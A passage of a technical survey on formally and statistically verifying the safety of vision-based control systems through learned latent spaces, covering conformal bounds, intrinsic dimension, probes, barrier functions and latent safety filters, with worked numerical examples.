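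The reason is an argument about ranks called *conformal prediction*. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the other 60, its discrepancy is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 58/61 (95.1%) chance of being among the lowest 58. The argument needs no assumption about the controller or the camera. With fewer than 19 runs, it would give no finite bound at 95%.

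If the small network's reachable positions are 0.50 to 0.62 and the trajectory bound is 0.03, the widened range is 0.47 to 0.65. In the mountain-car task, the car must be at 0.45 or beyond after 60 steps, so this range would pass. The action-based method instead widens the range of possible actions at every step, and the excess accumulates.

| Task | Sampling alone | Trajectory bound | Action bound |
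|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Pole on a cart | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

The table gives the share of safe cells that each method identified, with several small networks per task. The team decided which cells were safe by simulating ten runs from each. For every method, at least 97.9% of the cells it classified as safe were safe by that test.

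The method supports the claim that a run from a randomly drawn start stays within the widened set about 95% of the time. This is useful for assessing risk, but it does not cover every start. Geng and colleagues make the stronger claim that the widened set contains the image-based system's whole reachable set with 95% probability, although their argument about ranks concerns only one randomly drawn start. If 1% of the starts in a region behave very differently from the rest, the 58th of 60 results will usually come from an ordinary start, and the widened set will then miss the unusual runs.

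### When conditions change

These statistical bounds apply to new runs from the same distribution as the sample. A different camera, a dirty lens, another runway, winter light, a retrained controller or a change in where runs begin can invalidate them. The University of York gives similar examples for a self-driving car validated under particular conditions: visibility gets worse, confidence in the sensors drops, or the state of the road goes beyond the expected limits.

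If a shift makes no starting state more than four times as likely as before, a failure probability of at most 5% can rise to at most 20%. But if the shift introduces a condition that never occurred in the sampled distribution, no such factor exists, and the old data provide no bound. The guarantees of Ma and colleagues depend on the distribution only for the starting states. They hold under new lighting as long as every new image lies within ε of a generated one, but the test images cannot establish that for lighting nobody has recorded.

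In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a check for this problem. They divide the states into bins and record how often the vision system gives each estimate in each bin. They represent each probability as an interval wide enough to allow for the limited data. A model-checking program then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with the intervals. For a new environment, they collect fresh data and compute how likely the new probabilities are to lie inside the old intervals.

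The team tested the check on a simulated agent that must reach a waypoint whose position it estimates with some noise. In four test environments without a shift, the check gave confidences of 0.65 to 0.78. In ten environments where the shift was a constant error added to the estimates, it gave 0.0000 every time. These shifts were severe, as the agent succeeded in every run without a shift but in at most about half of the runs with one. The team left out smaller shifts because it could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model, so the results do not show whether the check detects a gradual deterioration. The reported confidence is also the median over all bins, so nearly half of the bins could fit worse than it indicates.

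### The wider debate about world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader research programme that also depends on a model. AI systems in critical uses would come with a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier derives from a safety specification and a world model. The guarantee is relative to that model, which should include more possibilities than the real world wherever feasible. If the model is wrong with probability at most q per step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.001 and the 238 steps of the braking study, that is 79%. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this leaves the problem of showing that the world model matches reality. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *in response to critiques of guaranteed safe ai* that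 a model can be sound without being exact, and that a monitor can switch to a backup controller when observations contradict it. Hatfield-Dodds answers that it is "risible" to call useful sound models feasible, and that a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. His point about the monitor is weak, since the guarantee is conditional and a monitor can detect when the condition fails. His point about feasibility is harder to dismiss. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also describes sound abstractions of physical laws as challenging to construct. The runway camera shows one reason why, since a set of images wide enough to include a single shadow can also include images that steer the aircraft off the runway.

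## What learned latent spaces look like

The generators in the proofs so far have between zero and ten latent variables, a number their designers chose. Whether so few variables can describe a camera's view depends on how many independent ways the view can change, which researchers can estimate from data. Researchers have also examined the latent spaces that networks learn when given far more latent dimensions than they need.

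### Counting dimensions from distances

Photographs of a clock with a single hand each have thousands of pixels, but one number, the angle of the hand, describes everything that changes between them. The photographs form a closed curve in pixel space, and a position on a curve takes one coordinate to describe. The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within the set, however many numbers each point has.

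The usual estimates rely on distances between neighbouring points. On a curve, a circle of twice the radius contains about twice as many points. On a surface it contains four times as many, and in d dimensions 2ᵈ times as many. Levina and Bickel turned this into a formula. If T₁ to Tₖ are the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours, the dimension near that point is about

(k − 2) / [ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)],

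and the average over all points is the estimate for the whole set. If the six nearest neighbours are 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2, 2.24 and 2.45 away, the formula gives 1.9, so the points probably lie on a surface. If the distances are 1, 1.19, 1.32, 1.41, 1.50 and 1.57, it gives 3.8. In higher dimensions the neighbours crowd together at similar distances.

*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), a study of language models, describes a method that estimates dimension from only the two nearest neighbours of each point. It divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds a value m with probability m⁻ᵈ, so it exceeds 2 for a quarter of the points on a surface and a sixteenth of those in four dimensions. On suitable logarithmic axes, the ratios fall on a straight line whose slope is the estimate of d.

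Both methods need close neighbours. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2ᵈ times as many points, or 16 times as many for d = 4 and about a million times as many for d = 20. Estimates of high dimensions are therefore much less reliable. Sensor noise also raises the estimate, because at distances smaller than the noise, the points spread out in every direction of pixel space.

### State variables from video

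*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used the Levina–Bickel formula to count the state variables of nine physical systems from video alone, ranging from a single pendulum to a lava lamp and a flame. A single 128 × 128-pixel colour frame contains 49,152 numbers but does not show how fast a pendulum is swinging, so a network received two consecutive frames and predicted the next two.

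The network compressed its input into a latent layer of 8,192 or 64 numbers, and Chen and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the points in that layer. They found four for a rigid double pendulum, which has two angles and two angular velocities, and six for a double pendulum with an elastic arm. Both are correct, but the team rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs, so a reported four could stand for any estimate between three and five. The correct dimensions for the lava lamp and the flame are unknown.

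The variables were hard to find even when their number was known. A network with a latent layer of only four numbers failed to train, so the team trained a second network to compress the larger latent layer to four numbers and reconstruct the layer from them. Long predictions stayed stable most often when they passed through these four variables, though each single prediction was less accurate.

The compressed variables encode the physical ones only approximately. A small network that estimated the single pendulum's angle from its two compressed variables was off by about 6°, and for the rigid double pendulum the error was about 10° for each arm. Errors of that size would matter in a safety proof with a limit on the angle.

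### How large current latent spaces are

World models for robots and games use much larger latent spaces. Many recent ones are *joint-embedding* models, which learn to predict the next image's latent point from the current image's, without generating images. One such model, *LeWorldModel* (2026), has an encoder that turns each image into 192 numbers. *Bilinear World Models* (Pariente, Boero and colleagues, 2026) uses that encoder. *Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests TD-MPC2, a joint-embedding model for control, with latent points of 128, 512 or 1,024 numbers.

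Video generators have even larger latent spaces. Wan 2.1 and Open-Sora 2.0 compress a clip of 81 frames into 21 latent frames and shrink each side of the image eightfold, according to *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026). At 480 × 832 pixels, each latent frame has 60 × 104 positions, so a clip has 131,040 positions, each with several numbers.

The last column below shows how many cells result from cutting each latent number's range just once.

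| Latent space | Numbers | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| V-MORALS (described below) | 3 | 8 |
| Joint-embedding model, adaptive size | about 8 to 55 | 256 to 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Joint-embedding model, fixed size | 192 | 6 × 10⁵⁷ |
| TD-MPC2, largest version | 1,024 | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| Wan 2.1, one clip | at least 131,040 | more than 10³⁹⁰⁰⁰ |

The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that world models in the Dreamer family combine a deterministic part with a random one, and that DreamerV2 built the random part from categorical variables instead of continuous ones. A verifier could in principle check every combination of categories, since there are finitely many, but 32 variables with 32 categories each already have about 10⁴⁸ combinations.

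*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) has the only latent space in the table that is comfortably small enough for a grid. It reduces camera images to black-and-white silhouettes and encodes short sequences of them into two or three numbers. It then divides this space into cells and builds a graph of the possible moves between them, much as in the runway proof. The graph shows which starting cells lead to success, such as a balanced pole, and which lead to failure.

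A third dimension helped in every task. The team scored the predictions by F-score, which is 1 only if the method finds every case it is looking for with no false alarms. The score rose from 0.54 to 0.84 for a humanoid robot that gets up from the floor, and from 0.29 to 0.81 for a pole on a cart. The cart and pole have four state variables, so any continuous encoder into three dimensions must map some different states to the same latent point. The encoder's training also used the outcome of each run, which may be why three dimensions predict success so well.

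An earlier version that encodes the true state instead of images scored 0.91 on the humanoid with the same two latent dimensions. When the team trained and tested the image-based encoder on noisy images, its humanoid score fell to 0.26 with two dimensions and 0.30 with three.

In *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026) tried to get a small description out of a large latent space. During training, their model predicts the whole next latent point from only the first k numbers of the current one, and k varies, so the most useful information tends to end up in the earliest numbers. Before each task, a small network uses the starting and goal images to set how many numbers the planner will use.

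With 192 numbers available, the planner used 8 to steer a dot through two rooms, 16 to move a cube with a gripper, and about 50 in the other two tasks. It succeeded more often than fixed-size models. The two-room task may need fewer than 8, since the dot's position has only two coordinates and 8 was the smallest number the designers allowed.

Dividing each of eight numbers into ten intervals gives 100 million cells, which a computer checking a thousand a second would finish in 28 hours. With 16 numbers, it would need about 300,000 years. Even an eight-number latent space can require dividing more than eight numbers, because the prediction network can take several past latent points as input, and each adds eight more.

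### Surfaces inside a large space

The encoded points in a 192-dimensional latent space may still form a simple set. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) tests an encoder that outputs 64 numbers on images in which only a position in the plane changes. After training, nearly all the variation in the output lay along two directions, and the encoder mapped a square grid of positions to a nearly square grid in latent space.

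Pariente and colleagues report something similar for harder tasks. Their model restricts how latent points can move:

z' = Az + M(z)a, with M(z) = B + Cz.

Here z is the latent point, a is the action, and A, B and C are tables of learned numbers. This form is called *bilinear* because it is linear in z when a is fixed, and linear in a when z is fixed. Training also rewards the model for inferring the action from two consecutive latent points.

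The team examined the latent points with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most variation, and so on. In the two-room task, the first two directions closely matched the dot's horizontal and vertical positions. In the tasks with a two-jointed arm and a T-shaped block that the agent pushes, most of the variation also lay on a two-dimensional surface, and angles appeared as circles. The cube task produced a more complex shape that did not fit into three dimensions.

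Pariente and colleagues acknowledge that PCA does not establish the exact intrinsic dimension. It can give too high a number because it counts straight directions. The clock photographs need one coordinate, but they form a circle, which extends equally in two directions, so PCA gives two. PCA also ranks directions by how much the points vary along them, so it can make a variable look unimportant when that variable barely moves the latent point but matters a great deal for safety.

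The block-pushing task suggests that this happens in practice. Its scene has five variables: two for the agent's position, two for the block's position, and one for the block's angle. A two-dimensional surface can't represent all five. Yet the planner solved 90% of these tasks, so much of the missing information is probably in directions with little variation. The apparent dimension follows the number of *action* variables, which is two in the three simpler tasks and five in the cube task. Training rewards this, but the dimension need not match the number of variables that affect safety.

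A verifier benefits from a surface only if it can skip the empty space around it. Aladin and colleagues do this by keeping only the cells that contain encoded training data and their immediate neighbours. A cell has 26 neighbours in three dimensions, but about 4 × 10⁹¹ in 192 dimensions. A verifier for such a space would need to describe the surface with a few coordinates, which amounts to training another small generator. Skipping cells also leaves out any state that the training runs never came near.

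Bilinear motion would make proofs easier because, for a fixed action, the next latent point is a weighted sum of the current latent coordinates plus a constant, which a zonotope can follow exactly. Pariente and colleagues depart from this form by rescaling M(z), which makes the motion nonlinear. They also add a correction network for planning, because the restricted form can leave systematic errors when objects touch.

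### Why a coordinate has no fixed meaning

Even physical state variables are not unique. Angle and angular velocity describe a pendulum, and Chen and colleagues mention kinetic and potential energy as an alternative, although the energies are the same for a swing to the left and its mirror image. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) describes this non-uniqueness as the main difficulty in choosing state variables automatically, even for simple systems. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) narrows the choice by training for variables that change smoothly over time.

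The problem is more severe for a generator's latent variables. Suppose a generator G produces images from a pair of latent values z, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density of z depends only on its distance from zero, so applying any rotation R to z leaves its distribution unchanged. A second generator G'(z) = G(Rz) therefore produces the same images with the same probabilities. The two generators cannot be distinguished from their images alone, and training on images does not favor either one.

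Suppose the first value in G controls the sun and the second controls the clouds, and R turns the plane by 45°. An engineer proves a controller safe for all latent values between −0.8 and 0.8, once with G and once with G'. Each proof is correct for its own generator, but the two cover different weather. With G, the proof covers a sun value of 0.8 together with a cloud value of 0.8, but no sun value above 0.8. With G', the same range covers sun values up to 1.13 when the cloud value is 0, but not the combination of 0.8 and 0.8.

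The rotation would not change a limit on the length of z, because a disc turned by 45° is the same disc. But other changes also preserve the Gaussian distribution, and some of them move points towards or away from the centre, so even such a limit has no guaranteed meaning.

A latent representation is called *disentangled* if each variable corresponds to one factor, such as colour or position. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no training method can learn such a representation from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. In their experiments, the methods enforced the properties they trained for, but the researchers could not identify well-disentangled models without labels.

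### What restores the meaning

The most direct remedy is to supply the variable during training, as with the sun's height in the generator for colour road images. If a rotation mixed the sun's height with another input, the generator would produce the wrong image for a given label, and training would correct the error.

The order of images in time also helps. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a world whose hidden variables are independent Gaussians and drift according to

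z' = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between consecutive moments. The encoder must produce latent points with a standard Gaussian distribution and place consecutive images as close together as possible.

They prove that the best encoder recovers the hidden variables exactly, except for a rotation or reflection, because distortions are harder to predict. Any latent coordinate is a combination of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts of the hidden variables, and a part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ from one moment to the next. With ρ = 0.9, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, and one that is half linear and half quadratic by variance has (0.9 + 0.81)/2 = 0.855. Training the encoder to keep successive latent states close therefore removes every nonlinear part. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument, apart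 from some standard background results that they assumed.

The remaining rotation doesn't affect a planner that only measures the distance to a goal, but it matters for a safety limit such as "more than 10 metres from the centre line", which depends on one direction in the latent space. A few labelled states can be enough to identify that direction. If the latent point is an exact rotation of N hidden variables, N labelled states that point in independent directions determine the whole rotation. *DSReg* (2026) aims for a stronger result without reconstructing images, in which each latent variable matches one variable of the world, though the order and signs may differ.

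Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which their guarantee holds. They trained encoders on images of the two-jointed arm and measured the match between joint angles and latent points by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. With joint angles drawn from a Gaussian, R² was 0.95. With images from a robot pursuing goals, a linear function of the joint angles explained at most half of the variation in the latent points. Predicting the angles from the latent points worked better, with an R² of about 0.8 at the best setting. The restriction to Gaussians is serious for vehicles because a car in normal use also pursues goals, so its recordings resemble the second case.

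The size of the latent space also affects how well it captures the hidden variables. When the world had eight hidden variables and the encoder had fewer than eight outputs, the encoder kept some variables nearly intact and lost the others. Too many outputs can also hurt. Achituve and colleagues simulated two oscillators with four state variables in total, and found that the R² for recovering those variables from the latent numbers fell from 0.98 with four numbers to 0.90 with eight. Their adaptive model kept an R² of 0.98 in its first four numbers, although it does not guarantee that each number matches a single state variable.

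Actions can also supervise the encoder. If a network must infer the action from two consecutive latent points, the encoder has to preserve the changes that actions cause. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* that this training helps preserve information relevant to control when the scene's appearance varies. Klindt and colleagues suggest that it might replace the Gaussian assumption for variables that actions can influence. The training doesn't directly teach the encoder to keep variables that the vehicle can't influence, such as the brake lights of the car ahead.

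### Reading physical quantities with probes

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a physical quantity from a network's internal numbers without changing the network. Kneifl and colleagues probed three video generators, using 200 simulated clips for each type of motion. They added noise to each clip, ran the generator once, and averaged its internal numbers around the moving object. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the physical quantity from these averages and tested it on clips not used for fitting.

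| Quantity (R²) | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Strength of gravity on a thrown ball | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Angle between two balls' paths before they collide | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Much of the information about speed was already in the noisy compressed clip that Wan received, where a probe reached 0.84. A probe for gravity on the same input reached only 0.27, so the network itself had combined information from several frames.

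An R² of 0.98 describes average accuracy. If the distance to an obstacle is spread evenly between 0 and 60 metres, that R² corresponds to a typical error of 2.4 metres. The worst error, which a proof would have to limit, can be much larger.

Probes can also fail when the scene changes. Kneifl and colleagues replaced the floor, swapped the ball for a can, moved the camera or added more balls. Without adjustment, 26 of 57 tests gave a negative R², which is worse than guessing the average. The readings still rose and fell with the true values, but on the wrong scale, which matters for a safety limit set in metres. After they corrected the scale and offset using ten clips from the new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora.

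Some quantities are hard to read from a latent space even in a familiar scene. *LeWorldModel* includes probes of PLDM, an older joint-embedding model that controls a robot gripper. Linear estimates of the cube's position had a correlation of 0.985 with the true values, but linear estimates of the joint velocities had a correlation of only 0.115. A small neural network raised the velocity correlation to 0.536. For a braking car, a latent space with accurate positions and poor velocities would be dangerous, because the stopping distance depends on speed.

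The result depends heavily on how powerful the probe is. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), linear probes of the V-JEPA family of video encoders scored 43% to 48% on a test of physical plausibility. Small neural network probes scored 72% to 88%, and probes that compare moments in time scored more than 93%. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) also reports that a nonlinear probe recovers positions and angles that are not always arranged linearly. A powerful probe shows that the information is present, but the probe itself may do much of the computation needed to extract it. This matters for verification because a linear probe turns a safety limit into a flat boundary in latent space, while a nonlinear probe adds another network to analyse.

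A linear probe can read a quantity that has no coordinate of its own. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found that two large video encoders spread the direction of a ball's motion over tens of dimensions, and that changing it meant adjusting dozens of them together. The encoders also used almost completely separate latent directions to distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones, so they do not seem to use one compact set of state variables for every purpose. A verifier could not cover all directions of motion in such a network by subdividing a single axis.

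### Readable variables and correct motion

A successful probe shows that a quantity is readable, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the internal numbers and see whether the output changes accordingly. Kneifl and colleagues pushed the numbers towards "rolling right" in clips where the ball would have rolled left. The ball reversed in some clips from each of the three generators, and never when they pushed towards "left" instead. They could not do the same for other quantities. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) lists other recent studies in which such changes altered a model's predictions.

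A proof also requires the predictions to change by the right amount. Francisco and colleagues tested this with TD-MPC2 on a swinging pendulum, whose state they disguised with a fixed random network. They trained 35 models with different latent sizes and training settings. Under six of the seven settings, the models predicted the motion ten steps ahead significantly better than a method that looks up similar recorded states.

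The team then changed the pendulum's state in the latent space and compared the model's response with a simulator's. A model that predicted no response at all would have a relative error of 1. The average error was 1.29 to 1.61 after ten steps, depending on the setting, and 1.73 to 2.27 after 25 steps. Errors were about equally large with latent spaces of 128 and 1,024 numbers.

The test was demanding because it used states outside the training data and a linear map from latent points to observations. The models may represent the pendulum's motion in a way that a linear map does not capture. But good predictions on ordinary runs are not enough for a verifier that computes reachable sets, because it also covers states that no training run visited and relies on the model's response to every change of state within a cell.

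## Carrying a proof from the latent space back to the real system

Applying a proof about the latent loop to the real machine requires bounding the latent model's error and identifying which latent points could represent a dangerous state. Lutkus and colleagues do both for barrier functions.

### A barrier in the latent space

A barrier function h gives every latent point a number, which is zero or more inside the region where the system should stay and negative outside it. In continuous time, it has to satisfy

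dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the controller and α is a positive constant. Suppose h is a vehicle's distance from a wall in metres and α is 4 per second. Two metres from the wall, the vehicle may approach at up to 8 metres per second. At 10 centimetres it may approach at 0.4 metres per second, and at the wall it may not approach at all. A run that starts with h above zero therefore never gets below zero.

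The inequality also has to hold just outside the region, where h is negative and the system must move back. At h = −0.05, for example, h has to rise by at least 0.2 per second. To prove safety, a verifier checks the inequality at every latent point, without following any runs.

The region must also contain only safe latent points. Lutkus and colleagues count a latent point as safe only if no unsafe real state maps to it. If the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent point, that point counts as unsafe, so the proof can't cover the safe state.

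### Two measures of the model's error

Let F(x) be the real machine's next state under the controller, and F_z(z) the next latent point that the model predicts. For each real state x there are two ways to compare them. The *forward conjugacy error* is the largest value, over all relevant states, of

‖E(F(x)) − F_z(E(x))‖.

This lets the machine move first and then encodes the result, and compares that with the model's prediction from the encoded starting state. If the machine reaches a state that encodes to 1.30 and the model predicted 1.25, the error at that state is 0.05. The *backward conjugacy error* is the largest value of

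‖F(x) − E⁻¹(F_z(E(x)))‖,

where E⁻¹ picks one real state for each latent point. It measures the same mismatch in the original state space. In continuous time, both definitions compare velocities instead of next states. Lutkus and colleagues prove that a small error of either kind is enough to transfer a guarantee.

A small forward error can be useless if the encoder is bad. An encoder that maps every state to zero has no forward error if the model predicts that the latent point stays at zero. But the unsafe states also map to zero, so no latent point counts as safe. Training a decoder alongside the encoder discourages such an encoder, although the theorem doesn't use the decoder.

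### The margin

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of h, and γ the forward conjugacy error. The encoded state of the real machine moves with a velocity that differs from the model's by at most γ, so h changes at a rate that differs by at most Lγ. For the real machine, the barrier inequality weakens to

dh/dt ≥ −αh − Lγ.

The right-hand side is zero at h = −Lγ/α, so h can fall below zero but not below −Lγ/α. With L = 1, γ = 0.2 and α = 4, the margin is 1 × 0.2/4 = 0.05. At h = −0.05, h rises at 0.2 per second in the latent model, which cancels the largest possible error.

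If h is a distance in metres, the machine may go 5 centimetres past the edge of the region. Engineers can allow for this by placing the edge at least 5 centimetres inside the set of safe latent points. The guarantee then holds for the real machine, as long as γ is an upper limit for every state in the region, including untested ones.

A larger α shrinks the margin but requires the controller to push back harder, which the motors or brakes may not allow. If time advances in steps, γ is the error per step and α can be at most 1, so the margin is at least Lγ.

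### Two vehicles and a pole on a cart

Lutkus and colleagues apply the barrier theorem to two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. One can move in any direction, and the other drives straight ahead at constant speed. Each has a position and a heading, which makes six state variables. A hand-chosen encoder reduces these to three: the two coordinates of the relative position and the first vehicle's heading. The latent model receives the other vehicle's heading separately, as a constant.

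An unknown disturbance can change the first vehicle's velocity by up to 1, so γ = 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the team designed the barrier for a distance of 5. In simulation, the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, and the original controller was on course to violate the requirement. The barrier kept them at least 4.5 apart, and the first vehicle still reached its goal. This encoder keeps all the information the requirement depends on, because the distance between the vehicles depends only on their relative position, but an encoder learned from data is not guaranteed to do so.

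The second experiment uses a learned encoder that compresses the four state variables of a pole on a cart to two latent numbers. It addresses stability with a Lyapunov function V, which should fall to at most ρ times its previous value at every step of the latent model. In the real system, the conjugacy error can add at most Lγ to V per step, so V settles at or below Lγ/(1 − ρ). The team estimated L at 25.60, γ at 0.0183 and ρ at 0.85, which gives a limit of 3.13. Computing the effect of the error directly gave 1.93, so the general formula was not very loose.

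A steep certificate can magnify a small error, here by a factor L/(1 − ρ) of about 171. The largest level of V at which the team could apply the theorem was 6.71. A conjugacy error a little over twice as large as the actual one would have left no valid region.

Many real states share the latent point where V is zero, and the system can move among them without changing V, so even V = 0 would not prove that the pole is upright and the cart is at rest. In the simulations the system settled at the correct state, but the theorem does not explain why. Lutkus and colleagues acknowledge that this is an illustration, not a rigorous proof, because they estimated the constants and the region from grids and sample runs.

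### One latent point, several next points

Better training can't always make the conjugacy error small. Reed and colleagues give an example with two state variables that follow

x' = x + y and y' = 0.1x − y.

The encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y. The next sum is x' + y' = 1.1x, which depends on x and can't be computed from z. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1, and z = 0. The next latent value could be anything from −1.1, if the real state is (−1, 1), to 1.1, if it is (1, −1). A model that predicts a single next value is wrong by at least 1.1 for one of these two states, so the forward conjugacy error is at least 1.1 for any such model that uses this encoder.

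The real motion is deterministic, but compression has removed the information that determines it. Reed and colleagues therefore predict a set that contains the next latent point for every real state with the given encoding. In the example, the prediction for z = 0 would be the interval from −1.1 to 1.1. The verifier then treats the next point as if an opponent chose it from the set.

They learn such sets by adding an unobserved coordinate c, which stands for the discarded information, and modeling the next point as a function of z and c. In the example, c could be x. A network computes c from the full recorded state during training, while c ranges over all its possible values during verification.

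The model is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts a function from recorded examples and attaches an uncertainty σ to each prediction. If the true function's roughness is at most B, the prediction is wrong by at most Bσ. With B = 5 and σ = 0.01, for instance, the verifier would widen the predicted range by 0.05 on each side.

### Convex encoders and safe regions

Verification also requires locating the goal and the obstacles in the latent space. Reed and colleagues take a large random sample of states from each region, encode them and draw the smallest convex shape around the encoded points. They expand the shape by a distance that depends on the number of samples, the encoder's Lipschitz constant and the desired confidence. With 500,000 samples per region, the stated confidence is at least 99.99%.

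The proof uses the whole expanded shape of each obstacle. For the goal, it uses only latent points outside the expanded shapes of all non-goal regions, so that no state outside the goal can map to them. Errors in either case then make the proof harder rather than falsely easy.

Reed and colleagues use a *convex* network as the encoder, meaning that each output is a convex function of the inputs. They also require full-rank weight matrices, a first layer that never gives two inputs the same output, and strictly increasing activation functions. A ReLU doesn't meet the last condition because it maps all negative inputs to zero, so two separate regions can map to one latent point. They say these conditions ensure that the real states behind a latent point form one connected set, and that the boundary of an encoded convex region comes from the boundary of the original region.

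The conditions listed seem too weak for the claim about boundaries. They allow the function softplus(x) + softplus(−x) + softplus(y) + softplus(−y), where softplus is a smooth, always increasing version of ReLU. On the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, this function dips to 2.77 at the centre but is at least 3.01 on the boundary. Sampling inside the square would reveal the dip, but the expansion formula depends only on how well the samples cover the boundary. The stated confidence therefore depends on checking that the trained encoder has no such dip.

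### Results for a robot with a laser scanner

Reed and colleagues then use the regions and the set-valued model to build a graph of latent cells, much like the one in the runway proof. They draw an arrow from each cell to every cell where a predicted next point, widened by the error limit, could fall. Everything outside the modelled region forms one unsafe cell with no exit. A cell passes if every path from it reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell first, and the result then applies to all real states that map to that cell.

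| System | Latent volume proved | Seconds to build the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 variables to 2 | 99.999% | 495 |
| 6 variables to 2, no obstacle | 100% | 1,817 |
| 6 variables to 2, one obstacle | 47.29% | 4,227 |
| 26 variables to 2, several obstacles | 48.15% | 6,239 |

The largest system is a robot that has to cross a room to reach a goal. Its state consists of two position coordinates and 24 distance readings from a simulated laser scanner. A neural network steers the robot using the readings and the direction to the goal. The learned latent space looks like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. The whole analysis took just under two hours on a desktop processor, including 503 seconds to train the encoder and 63 seconds to train the Gaussian process.

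Analysis in the original space did much worse. For the six-variable system without an obstacle, a similar analysis took 3,064 seconds and proved success only for starts already inside the goal. Even with three variables, an analysis from data failed in the original space. Slow-moving variables produced arrows from cells back to themselves, so the graph contained paths that never reach the goal. The compressed system avoided this problem by mixing slow and fast variables. Given the exact equations instead of data, the analysis succeeded in the original three-dimensional space.

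The 48.15% is a share of the latent volume, which may differ from the share of real starting positions. Some starts in the remaining volume are safe. Near one obstacle, a single latent cell contains both a start that succeeds and one that fails. Scanner readings jump when a beam moves past the corner of an obstacle. The model covers each jump with a connected set that includes values the scanner never produces, and the edges of the unproved regions follow these jumps.

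A verdict of failure doesn't prove that the real system will fail, either. In the six-variable system with an obstacle, about 60% of sampled runs from cells marked as certain to fail were safe and reached the goal, because the expanded obstacle included safe latent points.

The guarantee assumes that the full state is observable and free of noise, that the training data are sufficient, that the set of states reachable in one step is known, and that the roughness limit B is valid. Reed and colleagues use a type of Gaussian process that can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, and they assume that the true motion is practically identical to a function that fits the method. The scanner's guarantee depends on this assumption. But a very close approximation of a sharp bend can need an enormous B, which would widen every prediction.

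### Safety filters for camera images

Neither theory covers a robot that sees only images, since both require the full state. Methods for images are less rigorous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) proposes a *latent safety filter*, which takes the latent point and a proposed action and either accepts the action or replaces it.

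The filter depends on a value V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z')},

where z' is the next latent point that a world model predicts after action a. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies ℓ, which is negative if the image shows a failure. V is negative if failure is unavoidable, even when nothing has gone wrong yet. If ℓ is 0.6 now but the best available action leads to a point with V = −0.2, then V is −0.2 now as well. In one simulated run, a robot knocked two blocks that had fallen over by step 28. The classifier detected the failure only then, but V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

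In a low-dimensional space, a grid can be used to compute V accurately. The latent spaces here have 544 dimensions in simulation and 98,304 on the real robot, which is too many for a grid, so the team trained networks to approximate V on runs predicted by the world model.

The approximation worked well in a simple test with a car and a round obstacle. The filter's own controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starts where an exact controller can avoid it, and a network that received the true state avoided it from 246. When a simulated robot had to lift a block from between two others, the filter reduced the share of 50 runs in which a block toppled from 36% to 20%.

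A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles. A poorly trained controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter also worked with bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M bags, which are stiffer and move differently. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and V may each be wrong.

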